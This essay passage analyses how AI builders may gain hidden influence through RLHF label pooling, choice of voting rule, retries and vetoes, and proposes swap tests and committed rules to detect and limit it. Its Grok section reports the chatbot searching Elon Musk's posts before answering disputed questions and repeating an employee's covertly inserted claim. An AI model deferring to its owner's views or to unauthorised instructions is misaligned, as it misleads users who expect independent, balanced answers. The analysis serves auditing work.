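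Trying only two orders of people's opinions would not be enough. *Maya a1* (2026) studied a model whose answers to multiple-choice questions sometimes changed with the order of the options. Among the 12-option questions with unstable answers, trying two random orders revealed the instability in 48% and trying four revealed it in 82%. The study reordered answer options rather than people, but 20 people can be put in far more orders than 12 options, so a test would leave more orders untried.

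The value swap needs the most preparation. If the tester just exchanges the two texts, the writing style moves with the opinion, and the test becomes a name swap with two records reordered. To hold style fixed, each writer has to argue both sides in their own words. People who don't know the purpose of the test should then check that the two versions are equally clear. Using a language model to rewrite the texts is risky because it may replace both writers' styles with its own.

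### Scoring each person's view

A rater who sees no names scores how closely each summary matches each of the 20 opinions, from 0 to 1. Standard similarity measures are a poor substitute for these ratings. Cunningham and colleagues invented a debate about doughnuts in which John and Paul disagree. A summary that reversed their positions scored higher on BERTScore (0.72) than a correct paraphrase (0.62).

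The 900 summaries need 18,000 scores, so most of the rating has to be automatic. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that the best general-purpose language model had a correlation of only about 0.20 with human ratings, while a small model the researchers trained for the task reached 0.48. Because even 0.48 is modest, people should score a sample too.

The tester then calculates the gap between the summary's closeness to the opinion in favour and its closeness to the one against. Suppose the name swap gives these averages:

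| Builder's name is on | Closeness to opinion in favour | Closeness to opinion against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opinion in favour | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| The opinion against | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The summary leans towards the opinion in favour in both arrangements, perhaps only because that opinion is better argued. The effect of the builder's name is half the change in the gap, or 0.06. If the gap varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.10, one run of each arrangement gives a standard error of 0.07, too large to distinguish the effect from random variation. Ten runs of each reduce the standard error to about 0.022. The same calculation works for the value swap, with the two positions in place of the two texts.

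More runs on the same question don't show that the effect is general. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) checks whether a model's probabilities depend on the order of the answer options. It measures run-to-run variation separately from the effect of reordering, and cautions that its 120 comparisons per dataset come from only 30 distinct examples. Similarly, these 900 summaries cover only nine questions. A simple check is to count the questions on which the builder's name helped. If the name had no effect, the chance that it would appear to help on all nine is 1 in 512.

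When the system writes several drafts and then holds a vote, as the Habermas Machine does, the tester should score the drafts as well as the winner. If the builder's name shifts all 16 drafts towards the builder's view, the problem is in the writing step, and changing the voting rule won't fix it. If the drafts are balanced but the winner is not, the model that predicts people's rankings is probably the cause.

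## Extra weight from the builders' data

The Habermas Machine takes one opinion from each participant, but RLHF takes as many comparisons as each person will supply. One person may compare thousands of pairs of answers and another only twenty. Unless the developer corrects for this, people who supply more comparisons get more weight, and a company's staff can easily be the ones who supply the most. They can then outvote the public even though the code contains no reference to them.

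### Counting labels instead of people

A label is one recorded judgement: a request, the answer that somebody preferred, and the answer that the same person rejected. Developers call the people who supply labels annotators. The reward model gives each answer y a score r(y), and the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′:

σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

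Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the loss as a sum over all labels,

Σ ln(1 + exp(r(y⁻) − r(y⁺))),

where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Each label adds one term, and no term records who supplied it.

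According to Halpern and colleagues, this method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a correct answer. That is reasonable when annotators are picking the answer with the right date for a battle, because each additional label is more evidence. When people disagree because they want different things, adding up the labels amounts to an election in which each label is a vote.

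Suppose a company collects comparisons between a blunt answer (X) and a tactful one (Y) to many different requests.

| | People | Labels each | Total labels | People who prefer X | Labels for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 10 | 20,000 |
| Outsiders | 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 300 | 6,000 |
| Everyone | 1,010 | | 40,000 | 310 (31%) | 26,000 (65%) |

Staff are 1% of the people but supply half the labels. The loss is smallest when the predicted probability that X is preferred equals the share of labels for X, which is 0.65, so X's score ends up ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, higher than Y's. If each person had counted once, Y's score would have been 0.81 higher than X's.

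The next stage of training can widen the gap. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the language model's original probability of giving an answer y by a factor proportional to exp(β × r(y)), where r(y) is the reward model's score for y and β measures how strongly training favours high scores. A model that originally gave X and Y equally often would then give X 65% of the time with β = 1 and 96% with β = 5. If the reward model had counted each person once, the figure for β = 5 would be 2%.

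Many developers also replace the labels on each comparison with a majority verdict before training. If five annotators judge each comparison, and each label has a 65% chance of favouring X, the majority favours X 76% of the time.

### Which swaps reveal the extra weight

An order swap doesn't change the result here, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, and a name swap doesn't either, because the loss contains no names. A value swap between a staff member and an outsider who prefers Y does change the result, although the tester has to retrain the reward model to see it. The staff member's 2,000 labels now favour Y and the outsider's 20 labels now favour X, so the share of labels for X falls from 65% to 60%.

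X still wins after one swap, so a tester who looks only at the winner would miss the change. After four such swaps, X has 45% of the labels and Y wins, although 310 people still prefer X.

Replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with one that imitates a different voting rule doesn't remove the extra weight. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents losses that imitate Copeland's method and Kemeny's rule. It describes the Copeland loss as anonymous because the training objective averages identical losses over all instances. Each instance is one comparison, so this argument shows that the objective stays the same when two labels are swapped, but not when two people are. X still beats Y under this loss when it has 65% of the labels.

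Unequal numbers of labels matter only if the people who supply many labels differ from those who supply few. If 30% of the staff had preferred X, as 30% of the outsiders did, X would have had 30% of both the labels and the people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) averages a measure over pairs of answers, then recalculates it by averaging within each annotator first and then across annotators. An annotator with k cases in a category then gives each of them a weight of 1/k. The correction made little difference, as the two averages were within one point of each other in every category. Any developer who knows which labels came from the same person can make this comparison, and a large difference is a sign that annotators who supply many labels are changing the result.

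### The link with Borda's method

When a request has more than two possible answers, the Bradley–Terry loss behaves like Borda's method. Halpern and colleagues give the theorem for the ideal case of unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. The reward model then ranks the answers by their Borda scores, where an answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn competing answer.

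The proof starts at the minimum of the loss, where a small change in any one answer's score can't reduce the loss. This is true only if each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score raises the predicted win rate against every competitor, so the answer that wins more often must have the higher score.

A developer who pools labels draws a label at random instead of an annotator. In Fishburn's example of seven people, X beats Y by 9 points to 8 if everyone compares each pair of options once. Suppose one of the three people who rank the options Y, X, Z compares each pair three times. Her ranking then counts triple, and Y wins by 12 to 11. If she trades rankings with someone who ranks them X, Z, Y, that ranking counts triple instead, and X wins by 13 to 8. The same seven rankings can therefore produce either winner, depending on who does the most labelling.

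### Why removing identities makes this worse

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses "anonymous RLHF" for the standard practice of pooling everybody's labels and ignoring who supplied them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of features of the answers, and that people ask the finished system the same mix of questions as in training. They prove that the pooled model gives everyone, on average, the same benefit as a lottery. For each question, the lottery draws one of the people who labelled it, with a probability equal to their share of the labels, and follows that person's choice.

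In the company's example, each staff member has a 5% chance of being drawn and each outsider a 0.05% chance, so the staff decide half of all questions. If people always choose the answer they prefer, and each person's share of the labels is the same on every question, the result is what economists call a random dictatorship.

Nobody can correct this once the developer has deleted the identities. A list of 40,000 unsigned labels looks the same whether 20,000 of them came from ten people or from a thousand. Deleting identities therefore works against anonymity in the social-choice sense, because giving people equal weight requires a record of which labels came from the same person. A random code for each person is enough, although a long series of answers under one code may still reveal who gave them.

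Even if everyone supplies the same number of labels, their preferences may not get equal weight. Suppose Ann would score answer X 5 points above answer Y, while Ben and Carol would each score Y 2 points above X. Under the Bradley–Terry model, Ann chooses X 99% of the time, and Ben and Carol each choose it 12% of the time. If all three supply the same number of labels, 41% of the labels favour X, so a model fitted to the pooled labels leans towards Y. But the average preference is (5 − 2 − 2)/3, or 1/3 of a point, in favour of X.

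Wojtowicz and colleagues measure a person's welfare by subtracting one half from the probability that the person gets their preferred answer, then multiplying by the strength of the preference. A coin toss therefore scores zero. Always answering X would produce an average welfare of 0.17, while the pooled model produces −0.03, which is worse than tossing a coin.

Weighting each person's labels separately can close this gap. A model with the average preference of 1/3 would choose X 58% of the time, and pooled labels match this if Ann's carry 53% of the weight instead of a third. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove more generally that training can reach any weighted average of people's preferences if the developer can choose a weight for each person on each question. They also prove that if everyone has an equal share of the labels on every question, training can match at most one set of preferences,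 whatever the mix of questions. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly concludes that a developer cannot learn the best policy for a group from anonymous data.

"Any weighted average" includes one that gives the builders half the weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues concede that adjustable weights concentrate power in whoever sets them. They reply that anonymous RLHF already has weights, which are set by the choice of who enters the labelling pool and are not disclosed. An outsider can at least dispute explicit weights.

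They tested their methods on four sets of human choices. In the first, people chose which of two patients should get a kidney, and in the second, which charity should get donated food. The other two are the Moral Machine, in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare, and Community Alignment, in which people in five countries compared language-model answers. The welfare loss below is how far average welfare falls short of the highest achievable level when a randomly chosen person decides. Pooling gives the same result if everyone supplies an equal share of the labels and always chooses the answer they prefer.

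| Choices about | Comparisons per person | Correct predictions of a person's other choices | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 480 | 88% | 16% |
| Donated food | 45 | 80% | 31% |
| Self-driving cars | 69 | 60% | 42% |
| Language-model answers | 57 | 75% | 26% |

The loss was smallest where people agreed most. On kidneys, the gap between the majority and the minority averaged 66 percentage points, compared with 41 points on self-driving cars.

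Equal weights don't protect everyone. On the language-model answers, some annotators did worse than a coin toss under anonymous RLHF, and so did some under the model that maximised average welfare with equal weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues could prevent this by setting a minimum welfare for each person, which gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. The minimum lowered average welfare, and a small number of people accounted for most of the drop.

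### Better models of insiders

A system that gives each person one vote can still favour the people it has the most data about. Many such systems first predict what each person wants, and these predictions are better when there is more data about the person.

Partial pooling, a standard statistical method for making these predictions, estimates a person's view as a weighted average of their own answers and the group's. Their own answers get a weight of n/(n + k), where n is the number of answers they gave and k is a constant. k should be higher when answers are noisy and lower when people differ a lot. With k = 20, the weight is 0.98 for someone with 900 answers and 0.31 for someone with nine.

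Suppose the group average is the company's 65% for X, and an outsider has chosen Y nine times out of nine. The system estimates her preference for X at 0.69 × 65%, or 45%, and so records a clear opinion as near indifference. A staff member who chose Y 900 times out of 900 would get an estimate of 1%. If the group average were 75%, the system would record the outsider as slightly preferring X and would cast her vote for X.

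Nine answers are weak evidence, so partial pooling makes the estimate more accurate for most people by moving it towards the group average. But the error it introduces is always towards the group average, and here the staff supplied half of the group's labels. The developer can remove some of this bias by averaging over people instead of labels. The group average is then 31%, and the estimate for the outsider falls to 21%.

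The four datasets suggest that the amount of data matters. Predictions were best for the kidney choices, with 480 comparisons per person, although these are also a simpler subject than language-model answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues also split each person's comparisons into two halves and used each half to estimate how much each participant's data helped or harmed every other participant. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.90 for kidneys but only 0.08 for self-driving cars, so the car data gave little reliable information about who gained from whose participation.

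CEV would have the same problem. Yudkowsky allowed the machine's knowledge of a person to range from a complete readout of the brain to an approximate model. If the machine modelled someone poorly, her wishes could look muddled and spread out even if she had made up her mind, and they would then count for less.

In the 2004 text, spread and muddle weaken an objection more slowly than they weaken a wish for something to happen, so badly modelled outsiders would keep more of their power to block than of their power to propose. If the confusion grows too great, the young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. Calling a programmer would return the decision to a builder because the data on everyone else were poor.

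RLHF gives inconsistent people less influence, even without an explicit rule to do so. Suppose a staff member and an outsider supply the same number of labels. The staff member follows written guidelines and chooses X 95% of the time. The outsider prefers Y but is in a hurry, and chooses it only 60% of the time. X then gets 67.5% of the labels, even though each person supplied half of them.

Some of this inconsistency is normal. In the kidney data, people who saw the same comparison again changed their answer 6.9% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when labels contain this kind of noise, anyone can gain influence by answering as if their preferences were stronger than they are. A company that trains its own staff to answer consistently gets the same advantage without anyone being dishonest.

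### Choosing the questions

Builders can also change the result without supplying any labels, because they choose which answers people compare. An answer's Borda score depends on the other answers it is compared with, and the builders' own language model usually writes those answers.

In Fishburn's example, suppose the builders add three lightly reworded copies of Y, and people who compare two versions of Y choose at random. Three of the seven people prefer X to Y, so each copy adds 3 points to X's total. Each copy also adds an average of 3.5 points to Y's total, because Y wins half of the contests between them. X led 9 to 8 before the copies were added, and now trails 18 to 18.5 on average. The system would still pass a permutation test for any swap of values among the seven, because everyone compared every pair and everyone's labels counted the same.

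Builders can do this unintentionally, because a language model tends to produce many versions of the same few answers, as Halpern and colleagues point out. They describe a correction by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues that gives an answer less weight if other answers are similar to it. If the four versions of Y together have the weight of one answer, X leads by 9 to 8 again. But the builders usually also decide how to measure similarity.

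The mix of subjects also matters, because a real reward model uses the same parameters to score every answer. An adjustment that improves the model's fit to one comparison may worsen its fit to another. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can score answer B above answer A even if every annotator prefers A. This can happen when many other comparisons pull the shared parameters in a different direction. Builders who ask mostly about one subject could therefore change the model's behaviour on another, against everyone's wishes.

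### Who supplies the labels

How much a real system needs correcting depends on who labels its data. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, selected annotators with strong writing skills, hypothesizing that good writers would better judge which answers were helpful and harmless. OpenAI's ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer, and the paper presumes that the company uses these choices to train later reward models.

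Both practices could give some people more weight than others, though neither is evidence that staff outvote the public. Selecting good writers excludes people who write badly, whatever their values, and the builders decide what counts as good writing. Asking users reaches far more people, but heavy users can answer many more questions than occasional ones. To find out whether this matters, an outsider would need the number of labels from each person, the number of those people who work for the company, and the result recalculated with one vote per person.

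### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to divide the weight of each label by the number of labels its author supplied. In the company's example, this reduces X's share from 65% to 31%, its share of the people. It also reduces precision. The usual formula for the effective size of a weighted sample is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each label. Here it gives about 20,400, so the 40,000 weighted labels are only as informative as 20,400 equally weighted ones.

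Weighting by person also gives someone who opens ten accounts ten times the weight. Opening extra accounts wasn't worth doing when only labels counted. The developer then has to check that each account belongs to a different person, which requires knowing more about annotators' identities than many of them would like to reveal.

An equal quota is easier to explain than weighting. With a limit of 20 labels per person, the company keeps 20,200 labels and discards 19,800 that it has already paid for. The quota is almost as informative as weighting, because the staff's extra labels add little once each person counts the same. Asking every outsider for 2,000 labels instead would require two million labels.

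The quota also shouldn't be too small. If each person supplies only one label, a population that is indifferent between two answers produces the same data as one split evenly between two camps with strong opposing preferences, because each answer gets half the labels in both cases. Halpern and colleagues report that two labels per person are enough to distinguish such populations under mild assumptions, but the developer again has to know which labels came from the same person.

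A more thorough remedy is to learn a separate reward model for each person or type of person and combine the models explicitly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proposes averaging the models' scores, weighting each type by its number of users, then relabeling the data with the average before ordinary training.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) replaces the average with a vote. Its system learns a few shared scoring functions and describes each person by the weight they put on each function. Freedman cites research in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new person's weights. A jury of these personal models then ranks the language model's candidate answers, and instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-place votes. Near-copies don't affect this rule. In Fishburn's example, a version of Y beats X by 4 to 3 with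 or without the copies.

With Freedman's design, a tester could run a value swap by exchanging two people's weights, without retraining. But the shared scoring functions are still trained with a loss summed over labels. If staff supplied most of the early data, the functions may capture the differences that matter to staff and miss a difference that matters only to outsiders, which no weights on those functions could then express. In Freedman's tests with simulated annotators from different centuries, the choice of jury and voting rule changed the outcomes substantially.

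Choosing the jury at random from the people the system serves would stop builders from picking members who agree with them. A random panel of 100 from the 1,010 people in the example would typically be within nine points of the true 31% for X, so it would almost never choose X by mistake. Each member would have to supply 400 labels to produce 40,000. The panel could leave out small groups, since any particular ten people have a 35% chance of having nobody on it. Everyone has the same chance of selection, but after the draw 910 people have no say, so a developer who uses one panel for a long time should draw a new one regularly.

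## Extra weight from the builders' feedback, instructions and vetoes

Builders can weight everyone's labels equally and still get a result that suits them. They look at the output, change the system if they don't like it, and look again. Every version may treat people alike, but the builders' preferences still get extra weight because they decide when to stop.

### Three tries and sixteen

Yudkowsky considered what programmers should do if their first attempt at defining humankind's wishes failed. He would let them try about three definitions, but he called it gerrymandering to search through acceptable definitions for one that especially suited them. He measured the programmers' influence in bits. Choosing among k equally likely possibilities counts as log₂ k bits, so three tries would give them 1.6 bits of influence over the future. He urged extreme reluctance about trying sixteen, which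 would give them 4 bits.

Suppose every new design is anonymous and has an independent 10% chance of producing an output the builders like. The chance that at least one of k designs produces such an output is 1 − 0.9ᵏ. If the builders could rank all possible designs by how much they liked the results, the best of k random designs would on average beat k/(k + 1) of them.

| Tries | Bits | Chance of an output the builders like | Share of designs that the best one beats |
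|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 27% | 75% |
| 16 | 4 | 81% | 94% |

These figures are upper limits, since sixteen slight variations on one design may all give the same output. But all sixteen pass a swap test, so only the number of tries shows how much choice the builders had.

Yudkowsky did accept an automatic search for a workable definition under strict conditions. The search would cover few possibilities, stop at the first adequate one, and look only for coherence, without forcing agreement where none existed. Somebody would then check that the answer made sense. The restriction to coherence limits the builders most, because a program can measure agreement without using the builders' opinion of what people agree on.

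### Choosing the rule after seeing the votes

Builders don't need to invent new designs if several respectable voting rules will do. Suppose nine people rank three options.

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

Plurality picks A, which has four first places. Borda's method picks B, with 11 points to 8 each for A and C. A runoff between the two options with the most first places eliminates B. B's supporters prefer C to A, so C wins 5 to 4.

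All three rules are anonymous, so they pass every swap test. Yet a builder who casts one of the nine ballots and has seen the rankings can decide the result alone, because each option wins under one of the rules and the builder chooses the rule. Each choice also has a plausible public defence, since A has the most first places, B would beat either rival head to head, and C won the final round.

A value swap would expose the builder's extra weight if the tester could apply it before she chose the rule. Suppose the builder ranks C first and announces a runoff. If she had swapped rankings with a supporter of A who ranks the options A, B, C, the totals would have been the same, but she would have announced plurality and A would have won. The procedure as a whole, including her decision, is therefore not anonymous. In practice, nobody can rerun a person's decision with different opinions.

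Her power depends on knowing the profile. If one of A's supporters changes their ranking to C, B, A, plurality and the runoff both pick C, and none of the three rules picks A. But she doesn't need to see every ballot. In a town of 900 people with the original proportions, the closest contest is decided by 100 votes, so a decent poll would usually tell her which rule to choose.

### Off switches and steering wheels

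Vetoes let builders intervene after the rule has produced a result. Yudkowsky held that programmers must not tinker with a running CEV, since he counted tinkering as taking over the world, but that they may refuse to go ahead. They could halt the work, hold a team vote, or appoint a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and approves or rejects it with a single 1 or 0. He reasoned that a refusal leaves humanity no worse off. He also thought that the programmers must eventually set the machine irrevocably in motion and lose any special role.

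An off switch still breaks anonymity because it gives its holder a veto. Suppose five people vote on a change, a majority can adopt it, and one of them, a builder, can block it. If everyone votes by coin toss, the builder's vote decides the outcome with probability 11/16 and each other member's with probability 3/16. Without the veto, the probability would be 6/16 for everyone. Swapping two people's opinions reveals the difference, since the change fails if only the builder objects but passes if the builder trades opinions with a supporter. The tester has to include the veto in the system being tested, because a test of the voting code alone would miss it.

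The builder can use a veto only to keep things as they are, unless the builder can refuse an output and then present a new design. Two vetoes followed by new designs give the builder three tries, which is a slow way to steer the result.

The same reasoning applies when Yudkowsky's young AI finds people's wishes too confused to extrapolate. Suspending itself or shutting down is an off switch, and calling a programmer works like one if the programmer only confirms the suspension. If the programmer instead settles the question the AI couldn't, each choice between two answers is one bit of information, and ten such calls allow 1,024 combinations of answers.

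Arbital proposes an explicit veto for the people who contributed to the machine, in case 90% of humanity would, even on reflection, endorse a world in which they had rights but could create artificial people and hurt them. The machine would extrapolate everyone's wishes, then the contributors' wishes alone, weighted by contribution, and use the second result to approve or reject the first. After a rejection, it would leave out the parts of people's extrapolated decision-making that would disregard others if they had unchecked power, and check the new result the same way. After a second rejection, it would shut down.

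This procedure has three possible endings, so the contributors' input is at most 1.6 bits. The Arbital proposal also calls for the machine to remove from their reasoning any thought that the fallback might be better, so that they judge only whether the first result is too horrible to allow. It makes sense to ask anyone with a veto that question, but a human board can't remove its members' other motives.

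### Moral hazard against debugging

Somebody has to look at an output to check it, and looking creates a temptation to override it. In an Arbital example, ancient Greeks build a CEV machine. If they look at the future it has in store, the lack of glorious deaths in combat horrifies them. If they refuse to look, an unforeseen fault may turn their world into paperclips. Yudkowsky similarly argued that if Americans of 1800 had seen the year 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He thought that any good future was bound to contain something that would horrify people alive today.

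Arbital suggests a compromise in which one person looks and passes on only a 1 or a 0. After a 0, no other information may reach the programmers, and the page gives the example of a room with explosives that go off. Programmers who don't know what the judge disliked can't adjust the design to their own taste. They also can't tell whether the machine malfunctioned or the judge was just shocked, so they have little to guide the next attempt.

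Even so, one bit can be a valuable safety check. Suppose 30% of designs have a serious fault, and the judge rejects 90% of the faulty designs and 20% of the sound ones. The judge then approves 59% of designs, and only about 5% of those are faulty.

Retries weaken this protection if the builders' method is bad. If 90% of their designs are faulty, the same judge approves 17%, and more than half of the approved designs are faulty. The judge would reject twelve designs in a row about once in 44,000 times with the good method and about once in nine with the bad one. So if the judge approves a design after a dozen rejections, it has probably missed a flaw. Arbital also warns, without giving numbers, that the attempt that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

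### Grok's searches for Elon Musk's views

In July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4, a chatbot that can search the web and the social network X before it answers. Users soon noticed that it searched for Musk's opinions first on some disputed questions. Willison (2025), an independent researcher, reproduced this on his first attempt, as he describes in *Grok*. He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and told it to answer in one word. Grok's displayed reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel".

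Grok's behaviour varied from run to run. Willison also reports that when another user asked the question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, he got a long comparison of both sides. eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports that in tests by the news agency AFP, Grok cited Musk on certain questions but not on most. When asked about the New York mayoral election, it noted that one candidate's plan for a $30 minimum wage might conflict with Musk's vision.

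To see whether the system prompt was the cause, Willison got Grok to print this text, which a developer places before every conversation. It didn't mention Musk, and it included an instruction to look for sources representing all parties on controversial questions. He guessed that the model had connected xAI with its owner, and that xAI hadn't intended this. On 15 July, xAI gave much the same explanation, saying that when a user asked for Grok's opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has none, but that as xAI's product it should find out what xAI or Musk had said and align itself with the company.

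xAI's first response, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), was a note in the prompt by 13 July. The note explained that this was not the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI and that the company was working on a fix to the underlying model. By 15 July the prompt also told Grok to answer from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

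The displayed searches and the company's own account leave little doubt that Grok consulted Musk's posts, but they don't show how often the posts changed an answer. A swap test could measure that. The names have to be swapped inside the search tool, because the user's question named nobody. A tester could build a simulated copy of X that shows Musk's posts under the name of someone who disagrees with him, and that person's posts under Musk's name. If Grok's answers over many runs match whichever posts appear under Musk's name, his name is influencing them. Shuffling the order of the search results would not detect this, because Grok had already selected the posts by author.

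xAI could have run this name swap before release. An outsider without access to the search tool could do something cruder, such as asking a few hundred disputed questions and counting the searches that mention Musk.

### Instructions that name nobody

Musk also influenced Grok more directly, by objecting to its answers. WBUR (2025) reported that a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization and got the reply "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of his concerns.

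The New York Times measured such changes by replaying Grok's successive system prompts on 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July 2025, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025), more than half the answers had moved to the right and about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* adds that a business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. The system prompt was therefore effective but imprecise, since it moved many answers in the wrong direction from Musk's point of view.

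Builders can try again by editing a single line of the instructions. One such line told Grok to be politically incorrect. Swapping two users' names would not detect it, because it names nobody and replaces one rule with another, like a switch from plurality to a runoff. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a different instruction, which told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. A tester could detect that one with a name swap, by attributing the same opinion first to a newspaper columnist and then to an ordinary user.

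Someone other than the owner can edit the prompt. The Decoder reports that in May 2025 an employee acting alone added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's prompt, and that Grok repeated the claim in public until xAI disabled the instruction.

Later evidence about Musk's own weight is mixed. In November 2025, Grok ranked him above other public figures in fitness and intelligence, in posts that have since disappeared (The Express Tribune, *Grok AI makes bizarre claims that Elon Musk is fitter than LeBron*, 2025). Musk blamed "adversarial prompting" (Gamereactor, *Musk's Grok AI ranks him fitter than LeBron, stronger than Tyson*). Gizmodo described an informal name swap from the same month, in which a user told Grok that Musk attributed the fall of the Roman Empire to population decline, and Grok agreed. When the user attributed the same theory to Bill Gates, Grok's answer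 changed. Swapping names is the right kind of test, but a single pair of screenshots can't rule out ordinary variation between runs.

Grok doesn't simply repeat Musk's politics. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that in a Washington Post test in June 2026, Grok gave only left-leaning arguments on 40% of questions, only right-leaning ones on 33%, and both on 27%.

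In October 2026 the research studio Convovo forced two models to name a candidate in each of nearly 500 US election races. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. Grok cited posts or pages on X in 41% of its answers and a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that when the researchers switched off web search for a sample of 30 races, Grok made no choice in 27 and recommended Democrats in the other three. Grok's Republican tilt seems to have come largely from what it searched for and found. The study doesn't show that Musk's posts had special weight, but it shows why testers should include web search.

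### Fixing the rule and recording the tries

The surest way to stop builders from choosing a rule to fit the profile is to make them commit to one before anyone submits their values. They can do this by publishing the code, the prompts, the tie-break and the list of participants. If any of this must stay secret for a while, they can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. Anyone can later check that the builders ran the system they committed to. A builder with a good poll could still pick a favourable rule in advance, so people outside the project should agree to the rule or draw it by lot from a shortlist. In the nine-voter example, a fair draw among the three rules would give A, B and C an equal chance.

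Builders should fix the random seed in the same way. The seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, and it can decide a close result. Yudkowsky's examples of seeds are 32-bit numbers, of which there are about 4.3 billion, so a builder who could secretly try them all would have up to 32 bits of influence. He suggested, half in jest, rolling thirteen six-sided dice, the fewest with enough combinations to cover every 32-bit seed. Rolling them in public would prevent anyone from choosing the seed.

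Builders can commit to a rule early and still debug it on profiles that don't decide anything. The builders of the flood-plan system could work for months on surveys from other towns, then run the finished system once on their own 200 residents. They should write down beforehand which faults would justify a second run, such as garbled text or a recommendation for a plan that isn't on the list, and disliking the chosen plan should not count as a fault.

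A log should record every time a builder sees an output from the real profile and then changes the prompt, the rule, the data, the seed or the list of people. Outsiders can then judge how surprising a convenient result is. If builders would like 10% of possible outputs, getting one on the first try is a modest coincidence, but getting one within sixteen tries is to be expected.

The log also has to be complete, which it won't be if staff keep it by hand. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, but Willison noticed that the published history was missing a sentence the company had blamed for Grok's antisemitic answers in July 2025. In the Convovo study, every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the researchers could neither see nor remove. A swap test can still cover this hidden text by treating it as part of the system, but outsiders can't tell when the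 text changes.

People outside the project should hold the veto, and the builders shouldn't choose them. If programmers appoint a Last Judge after learning how sixteen candidates would react, they in effect get sixteen tries. Drawing a panel by lot from the people the system serves avoids this, but somebody still has to decide how many objections are enough for a veto. If one person in ten finds an output intolerable, a panel of twelve will include at least one such person 72% of the time, but seven or more only about once in 20,000 draws. Requiring a majority would therefore leave that minority unprotected, while requiring only one objection would let one eccentric block everything, so a threshold of two or three is a reasonable compromise. Builders can also keep an emergency off switch, as long as they need the panel's consent to restart with a different design.

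## Testing the training process by exchanging people's values and retraining

A log of the builders' changes lets outsiders see what the builders did, but not how much each person's feedback counted. A tester can measure that in the Habermas Machine by swapping participants' records, because the system takes their opinions as input every time it runs. A chatbot trained with RLHF doesn't use its annotators' labels when it answers a question. The labels have already shaped its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, and a tester can't pick out one person's contribution and swap it with another person's.

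In social choice terms, the whole training process is the aggregation rule, everybody's labels are the profile, and the finished model is the rule's output for that profile. Anonymity depends on what the rule would return for a different profile, so testing it requires another training run. Putting a builder's name in a prompt tests only how the model treats that builder as a user.

### The procedure

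The tester doesn't have to repeat all of training. A developer first trains a language model on a huge amount of text and only later uses people's labels, so every run can start from the same pretrained model.

1. Save a copy of the code, the settings, the pretrained model and the labels, and allow no further changes.
2. Retrain on the original labels and compare the result with the released model. If they differ more than repeated training runs usually differ from each other, the copy is incomplete.
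3. Pair builders with outsiders who disagree with them. As a control, pair outsiders with other outsiders who disagree with them about as much.
4. Exchange the values within each pair, but keep the number of labels in each record and the questions they answer.
5. Retrain on each version of the labels, using the same list of random seeds.
6. Ask every model the same held-out questions, which played no part in training, and record how often it gives the answer the builders favour.
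7. Compare the shift from the builder pairs with the shift from the outsider pairs.

The linear model of Wojtowicz and colleagues shows what to expect. The collective preference is the sum of wₙθₙ over all people, where θₙ describes person n's preferences and wₙ is that person's weight. If a builder b and an outsider o exchange preferences, the sum changes by

(w_b − w_o) × (θ_o − θ_b).

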